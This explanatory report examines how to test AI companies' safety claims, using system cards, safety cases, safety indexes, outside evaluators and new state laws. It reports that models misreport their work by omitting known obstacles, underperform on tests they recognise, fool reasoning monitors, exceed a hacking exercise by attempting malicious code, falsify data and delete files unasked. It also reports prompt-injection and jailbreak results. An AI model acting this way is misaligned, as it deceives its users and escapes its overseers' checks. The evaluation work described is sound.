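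Researchers can learn more about what companies actually do by starting from their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) breaks companies' 2023 pledges into separate indicators, such as whether a company published the results of deliberate attempts to make its model misbehave. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes compliance with voluntary commitments as uneven.

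### How chatbot developers write about safety

Annual reports are written for investors. To see what the public reads, De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used Google to search each company's site for words such as "harm", "trust" and "safety", and took the first 25 relevant results. They labelled the passages by theme and interpreted how the wording presented the companies.

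They concluded that the companies spread responsibility across themselves, users, governments and civil society, but left it unclear who would answer for actual harm. Google, for example, wrote that companies and developers are "at the frontline of defense" against misuse. In the same document, it advised governments to be cautious about changing liability rules because the wrong rules "might place unfair blame".

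Another reader could interpret some of these passages differently. Anthropic's statement "We know we can't do this work alone" could be a way of spreading the blame or a plain fact about a difficult problem. De and colleagues were more likely to notice the first meaning because they used critical discourse analysis, which looks for how language creates and maintains power. They also defined safety broadly, to include fairness and equal access, which makes a company that uses the word more narrowly look evasive. They published their documents and list of themes, so a reader with other assumptions could repeat the analysis.

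Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, examined the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. None of the four identified who on its staff, management or board was accountable for responsible AI. Anthropic, which they didn't study, makes an officer responsible for its safety policy, but that is different from stating who answers for harm. Terms of use, such as Microsoft's, are often clearer on that question.

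Aaronson and Moreno also asked the four chatbots how their developers had trained them to respect users' rights and avoid bias. All four answered that the developers had filtered the training data. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot can't reliably report how it was trained. The researchers acknowledge this but think the answers still reflect the developers' priorities.

### The limits of counting words

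Counting words avoids the problem of interpretation but creates other problems. Aaronson and Moreno searched three developers' technical reports for 24 groups of terms linked to responsible AI and found 391 uses in about 97,900 words. That is 0.4%, though they print it as .004%, the proportion with a percent sign added.

Almost half of the 391 were forms of "safety", and "human rights" never appeared. But the count for "responsible" included "responsiveness", and the count for "accountability" included "account". It is also hard to say whether 0.4% is low. The reports mainly explain how the models work, and the researchers had no other technical reports to compare them with.

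Wilfley and colleagues counted far more uses of "safe" than of "ethics" on OpenAI's website. Only 16 of 424 articles contained "ethics" or a related form, and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced a new compliance chief and used the word to describe his previous job title at Uber. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them mentioned ethics in the text.

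They did not adjust the yearly totals for how much OpenAI published, so some of the rise in uses of "safe", from 64 in 2022 to 687 in 2024, may only reflect more articles. Comparing "safe" with "ethics" within one year avoids this problem. The count for "policy", which peaked at 143 uses in 2017, can also mislead. Most of those uses had nothing to do with government or company rules, because in reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error, a policy is the method a program uses to choose its next action.

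Wilfley and colleagues concluded that OpenAI engages in significant ethics washing. Their counts don't establish that, because a company that hardly mentions ethics gains little reputation from the word. The charge would fit better if OpenAI used "safety" mainly to improve its reputation, but showing that would require comparing its statements with its decisions.

### How consumers judge false claims about AI

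Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, tested how people react when a company's claim about AI turns out to be false. They use the term "AI washing" for denying the use of AI as well as for exaggerating it. They asked 401 Americans to imagine buying health insurance from a fictitious company that said either that it used AI or that it didn't. Later in the story, the participants fell ill and the insurer paid less than they had expected. They then learned whether it had really used AI to calculate their cover, and rated the company from 1 to 7:

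| | The insurer had used AI | The insurer had not used AI |
|---|---|---|
| It had said it used AI | 2.49 | 2.44 |
| It had said it did not use AI | 2.12 | 3.39 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compared insurers that made the same claim, some truthfully and some falsely. When insurers said they used AI, the false claim scored about the same as the true one, but when they denied using it, the false claim scored 1.27 points lower. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla concluded that consumers punish a company for hiding its use of AI but not for falsely claiming to use it. Ratings of how likely people were to renew and how betrayed they felt followed the same pattern.

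Among insurers that had behaved in the same way, however, falsely boasting of using AI lowered scores more than falsely denying it, compared with telling the truth. An insurer that didn't use AI scored 3.39 if it told the truth and 2.44 if it boasted of using it, a loss of 0.95 points. An insurer that did use AI scored 2.49 if it admitted this and 2.12 if it denied it, a loss of 0.37.

Put simply, the table shows that people disliked the insurer whenever it claimed to use AI or actually used it. Only the insurer that did neither fared much better. Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) describes earlier experiments with consistent results. In one, people read descriptions of a smart television that were identical except that some included the words "artificial intelligence". Across the experiments,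 mentioning AI lowered emotional trust and made people less willing to buy.

Health insurance may be an extreme case, because many Americans already suspect insurers of using AI to refuse claims. The researchers also told every participant the truth about the insurer, so the experiment shows how people judge a company once they have been told, not whether they would have noticed themselves. Real customers of an insurer, or of Klarna, rarely get that information.

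### Whether responsible wording raises trust

No published experiment seems to directly test whether a company gains trust by making unsupported claims that its AI is responsible. The closest evidence comes from studies of labels.

In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024), labelling AI in cars "trustworthy" had no statistically significant effect on whether people thought it takes advantage of its users, though their answers were slightly more favourable with the label.

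Certification labels, which imply that somebody has checked the system, have had mixed effects on trust. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which they increased trust and another, by Wischnewski and colleagues, that found no increase. One proposed explanation, described in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), is a tipping point, where a label stops raising trust once people consider the system trustworthy enough.

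People seem to care who makes the claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites polling in which Americans preferred independent experts to companies assessing their own AI, and research from several industries finding that audits made organisations' claims more credible than self-reporting did. *Trust in AI* (2024), a review of research, adds that people may trust a company less if they think it is only pretending to follow ethical guidelines. But people have to notice the pretence first, which is difficult when a careful company and a careless one can publish the same statement.

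How much people say they trust an AI may also differ from how much it influences them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a study of 2,610 people, warnings about an AI's flattery lowered trust in it but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them.

Researchers could test the effect of the wording itself by showing hospital managers the same AI tool with or without a paragraph about rigorous safety testing, and with or without the test results. If managers were as willing to buy the tool after seeing the paragraph alone as after seeing both, the wording would be persuading them without evidence. If the paragraph made no difference, companies would be gaining less from such statements than critics assume.

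## How to check whether a safety claim is grounded

A hospital manager choosing software has to decide how much weight to give a company's safety assurance. Most of the checking requires no technical training, only the company's own documents, a close reading of the claim and some patience.

### Six steps

1. Copy the exact sentence and note its date and source, because companies edit their launch pages. OpenAI raised some of the scores for its GPT-6 Astra model after publishing them, according to Fortune (2026).
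2. Describe a result or event that would make the sentence false. If nothing would, the sentence expresses an attitude and can't support a decision.
3. Find the measurement behind it, including what the company tested, how many times and with what result. The system card is usually a better place to look than the launch post.
4. Compare the test with real use. Check whether the testers used the same version, settings and kind of material as customers will.
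5. Look for someone outside the company who could contradict the sentence. That person needs access to the relevant facts and freedom to publish.
6. Ask which decision would have changed if the result had been bad. If the company would have launched anyway, the test had little to do with its decision.

When a sentence fails one of these steps, the reader knows what to ask the company for.

The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, has two sentences to practise on, both quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In one, OpenAI wrote that it had applied "our strongest safeguards yet" to the models. In the other, it wrote that they "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra, released in September.

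### "Our strongest safeguards yet"

"Yet" limits the comparison to OpenAI's own earlier releases. "Strongest" could mean the most numerous safeguards, the most expensive or the hardest to get past, and only the last matters to someone worried about misuse. In that sense, the claim would be false if people seeking dangerous help succeeded more often with GPT-6.2 than with GPT-6 Astra.

In support, OpenAI says it restricted the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals to a smaller approved group, expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened the containment around internal training and testing. But a list of measures doesn't show how often they fail.

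OpenAI also reported two results that count against the sentence. The models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz thinks this solved only part of the problem. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Neither result proves the sentence false, because filters outside the model can make up for its weaknesses, but only a test of the complete system could show that they do.

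OpenAI has published something close to such a test before. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from the testing company Gray Swan, which tried 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page. With Astra's safeguards on, attackers had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

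The test is useful because someone else could repeat it and get a different answer. A reader can also work out its limits, since attackers don't have to stop at 15 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 8.5% within 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt, and an attacker who tried 100 times would succeed about 45% of the time. The real figure would be lower because some targets are harder than others.

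OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in the same card on the model without its production safeguards, so they help show whether training has improved the model but can't support a claim about those safeguards.

Outsiders also tested GPT-6.2, although the results Mowshowitz describes are mostly about what the models can do. These results still matter because the strongest safeguards yet may not be enough for a more dangerous model. On high-level biology tests, OpenAI's own results slipped slightly, while Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects the model noticed it was being tested and did not try as hard.

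The sentence also doesn't include a failure rate at which OpenAI would have delayed the launch. It may well be true, but it is ungrounded as written. A buyer could ask OpenAI to replace it with the success rates of the same attacks on both models, with safeguards on.

OpenAI made a bolder claim in September, when it called GPT-6 Astra "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. The alignment tests in the system card compared Astra with OpenAI's earlier models. Those tests could support "our most aligned model", but a claim about every model in the world would require running the same tests on Claude, Gemini and other rivals.

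### "More likely to omit known obstacles"

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that, in two tests, the models more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. For example, an accountant might ask an agent to total a year's invoices when the March file is missing. The agent adds up the other 11 months and says it has finished, without mentioning March.

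OpenAI's sentence would be disproved if someone ran the two tests on both generations of model and found that GPT-6 Astra omitted obstacles just as often. But the sentence leaves out the size of the change. In a related test, OpenAI took away a model's search tool and counted how often the model failed to report that it was missing. GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra, so a reader needs the actual rates to know whether GPT-6.2 lost a little of that improvement or most of it.

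OpenAI said in September that, for its coding deception test, it chooses tasks likely to provoke dishonesty. It also runs its deception tests without the standard instructions its own apps use to prevent such behaviour. If it tested GPT-6.2 this way, the rates overstate how often a ChatGPT user would meet a hidden obstacle. The comparison between models is still fair, since both faced the same tasks.

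OpenAI says that instructions it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. Companies that build their own products on GPT-6.2 have to write their own instructions, so the unfavourable result may describe those products better than it describes Codex.

Outsiders can easily check this claim. A business could give the model 100 of its own tasks, each with a file missing, and count the reports that don't mention the missing file. If every report mentioned it, the rule of three would put the true rate of omission below about 3% for tasks like those. This test needs only an ordinary account and an afternoon of reading, whereas testing whether a model could help to make a weapon requires specialists and secrecy.

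The decision to release the models is harder to assess. OpenAI promised in 2025 to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and in this case it released the models, published the result and offered a partial remedy. That may have been sensible, but a reader can't tell what rate of omissions would have blocked the release.

The sentence is well grounded, and it is more believable because OpenAI had no commercial reason to invent it. But admitting a small fault can make the claims around it look more candid than they are. In the same passage, OpenAI said the models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests.

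### When a test finds no failures

Developers also report tests in which a model never misbehaved. After one of its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI gave its models extremely difficult hacking puzzles and planted an easier target that was out of bounds. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded its warning that finding no failures doesn't show that the model will behave reliably elsewhere.

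An outside test had already shown why the warning was needed. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, simulated a hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went beyond the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it went beyond the exercise in 2 of 500 runs. The institute could not tell how much of this behavior was due to Astra suspecting it was in a simulation. OpenAI published these findings in its system card, so readers who went past the summary could compare them with the company's figure of zero.

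Small changes to a prompt can also have a large effect. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task, and Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified data in none of 20,000 runs, which puts the rate below about 0.015%. That bound applies only to prompts that include the explanation, which few real users would write. Apollo had three days for its tests, and in 41% to 51% of samples Astra mentioned that it might be under evaluation. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

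OpenAI's most realistic test used 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Each model continued the work in a simulated workspace, and OpenAI counted the actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra took 34 such actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took 73, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI acknowledges that the result is more informative about its own use of the model than about use by customers, who give the model different work.

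### Safety cases

The six steps check one sentence at a time, but a developer that calls a model safe to release is relying on many claims. A safety case sets these out as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use under stated conditions. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, after the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people.

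The main claim depends on supporting claims, and each of those depends on evidence. Critics can then say exactly where they disagree. The argument Anthropic made about Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 is short enough to show the structure:

| Part of the argument | Anthropic's version |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The risk from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research and development is very low |
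| Supporting claim | Opus 4.6 can't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic |
| Evidence | Mainly a survey of 16 Anthropic staff |

The table follows METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which explains that Anthropic relied on the survey because the model had already outgrown most of the automated tests. The supporting claim reasonably supports the main one, although a model could speed up research considerably without being able to replace anyone. The evidence is weaker. Staff who use the model every day are well placed to judge it, but they work for the company that wants to release it. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had agreed, up to one in six of their colleagues could have disagreed.

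A long argument can also be weaker than it looks. If a case needs five independent claims to be true and each is 95% likely, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%. Several safeguards that could each prevent harm on their own strengthen a case, because all of them must fail before harm occurs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of being badly misaligned and that a monitor misses 10% of such cases. The chance that the model is badly misaligned and the monitor misses it is then 1%.

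That calculation fails if the same cause defeats both protections. A model that can recognise tests and hide its reasoning could pass the alignment tests and also evade the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the models that passed the tests, the figure is 5% instead of 1%. OpenAI uses alignment as Astra's main protection and monitoring as an additional one, and it reported both more awareness of testing and weaker monitoring, so the concern isn't only theoretical.

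The company that writes a safety case usually wants to conclude that its product is safe. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people, although it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the people who prepared the case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

Outside reviewers can counter this tendency. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR saw the unredacted drafts and asked for more evidence, and both Anthropic's report and the review went through several revisions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but that more analysis would help in places. METR could check far more than the public can, though it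 still depended on Anthropic for the evidence.

### What the AI Safety Index measures

Buyers rarely have time to examine a full safety case, but an index lets them compare companies quickly. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, asked seven AI and governance experts to grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The experts judged 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey of the companies, with evidence up to 3 June. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades and did not publish individual ones.

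These are the July 2026 results for four of the measures:

| Company | Overall (maximum 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D |
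| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

Existential safety is about whether a company has a credible plan for keeping very powerful AI under control. No company, including the three that published the most, scored above a D+ on it.

The letter grades exaggerate some differences in score and hide others. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score was only 0.02 points below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If all seven reviewers counted equally, one of them could have closed that gap by rating OpenAI 0.14 points higher. Google DeepMind also got a C, but its score was more than a quarter of a point below OpenAI's.

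The reviewers are best placed to notice differences between a company's promises and its later conduct. They concluded that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI gave reassuring public messages that differed from their companies' commercial decisions and positions on legislation. They also noticed missing governance arrangements. For example, they could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind can stop a release without its executives' agreement.

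The index has several limitations. The four lowest-ranked companies, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer the survey, according to Axios. Their safety practices may be poor, or the reviewers may have had too little information to give them credit. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers that publish their models for others to adapt, because the businesses using those models choose the safety controls. The institute has also long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, and several reviewers share its concerns, so a different panel might have graded more generously.

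The grades are for companies, not products. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the grades don't certify how safely a model performs in use. A hospital could learn from the index that Anthropic discloses more than DeepSeek, but not whether either company's model misreads discharge notes. Because of the June cut-off, the grades also don't reflect the Hugging Face hack or anything released since.

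### Transparency scores and reporting standards

Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 for how much they disclose about building their models, the models themselves and how people use them. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the researchers changed some indicators and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

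A high score means that outsiders have something to check, which helps them find the measurement behind a claim. It doesn't mean that the measurements are reassuring. A developer could get full marks by thoroughly documenting a dangerous model, while a careful company that keeps its tests confidential would score badly.

Reporting standards go into more detail about individual tests. STREAM, a standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, asks developers to explain what a test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. It was developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, research and industry. A developer that followed it would explain much of how it got from test scores to conclusions.

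Developers need this kind of prompting. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that OpenAI does not always properly explain its tests in the GPT-6 Astra system card. OpenAI noted on the launch page that each score was the highest at any effort setting, which controls how much work the model puts into an answer. A customer who uses a lower setting may get worse results than advertised.

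A reporting standard can help readers spot missing information, but a developer can follow it fully and still be reporting a bad test. Only someone inside the company can tell whether the developer also ran tests it didn't report.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments of the company's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval.

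Anthropic can still redact some material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* gives the categories as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees. Anthropic has three levels of outside access:

| Level | What evaluators can see | Can they publish without approval? |
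|---|---|---|
| Lowest, including SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Enough for a narrow review | No |
| Middle | More information | Yes |
| Highest, so far only METR | Almost what an employee can see | Yes, apart from the redactions |

Embedded evaluators can find what public documents leave out, such as an unfavourable test missing from the system card or an incident that staff discussed but did not announce. They can also see what happened after a bad result, which is the best evidence described here on the question about decisions.

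The six independent researchers with employee-level access to Anthropic can't see everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks, but Krell said banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established practice. Six people who also design their own tests will have to choose which documents to read. Krell's company sells security services, but his argument about staffing does not depend on that.

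Redactions can make a safety claim harder to check. In November METR published a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that "we redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

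Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. McCandlish's reason is fair, since publicly explaining how to speed up AI research could increase the danger METR was studying. But readers then have to trust METR on the points that matter most. The reasons he gave are also broader than the categories that apply to the embedded team, so the team's first report will show how narrow those categories are in practice.

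The new terms improve on an earlier arrangement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which companies could not veto the final report but could withdraw silently before approving the use of their confidential information. Readers could not have known whether a company had pulled out because of what METR found. Anthropic's arrangement is public, so people would probably notice if it ended. But METR still has this access only because Anthropic chooses to give it.

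### What the law requires

Legislators have begun to require some of these disclosures from the largest developers. The state entries below follow accounts by the business news site The Paypers and the law firm Morrison Foerster, and the White House deadlines come from Reuters:

| Rules | Timing | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
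| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Have an independent auditor examine the company every year |
| White House agreement, voluntary | Auditors by 31 December 2026; minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor |

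These rules let outsiders compare a company's conduct with a fixed text, and they should reveal some incidents that a company would prefer to keep quiet. The state laws apply only to large developers of the most advanced models, so they would not have helped the hospitals that bought software from Pieces. For such buyers, substantiation and other consumer law still matter most. Incident reports also go to the state first, and California plans to publish only anonymised yearly summaries, so a buyer may learn that an incident occurred but not which company was responsible.

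California's ban on materially false or misleading statements comes closest to a law against ungrounded safety claims, but it covers only catastrophic risk, defined as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. A false hallucination rate or a misleading promise to parents would normally fall outside it. "Our strongest safeguards yet" might fall within it, since the claim is partly about biological weapons and cyberattacks, but a prosecutor would have to show which meaning of "strongest" was false. It would be easier to prove that a published attack success rate was false.

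The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, the same as California's limit. Gallagher noted that Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year in the spring of 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

Audits could do more than penalties, depending on the standard the auditor uses. Gallagher argues that an auditor who checked whether Anthropic followed its Frontier Compliance Framework would probably find that it did, because the company wrote the framework to be easy to satisfy. She contrasts this with financial audits in the US, where an independent board writes the accounting standards under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The policy writer Dean Ball disagrees with her about California's law, arguing that AI changes too fast for legislators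 to set the best standards now. An independent technical body that could update its standards would meet part of his objection, but no such body yet sets binding rules for AI developers.

The White House timetable has the same problem. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire auditors by the end of December, a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due. Until those standards are set, an auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules, but has no agreed way to judge whether those rules are good enough.

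Illinois will have the same problem if its auditors mainly check companies against their own frameworks, because developers can rewrite those frameworks, as Anthropic has done repeatedly. An auditor could truthfully report in 2028 that a developer had kept every promise in its current framework, even if the developer had removed the most demanding promises from an earlier version the year before. Besides checking the auditor's verdict, readers can compare the framework with its earlier versions to find such changes.
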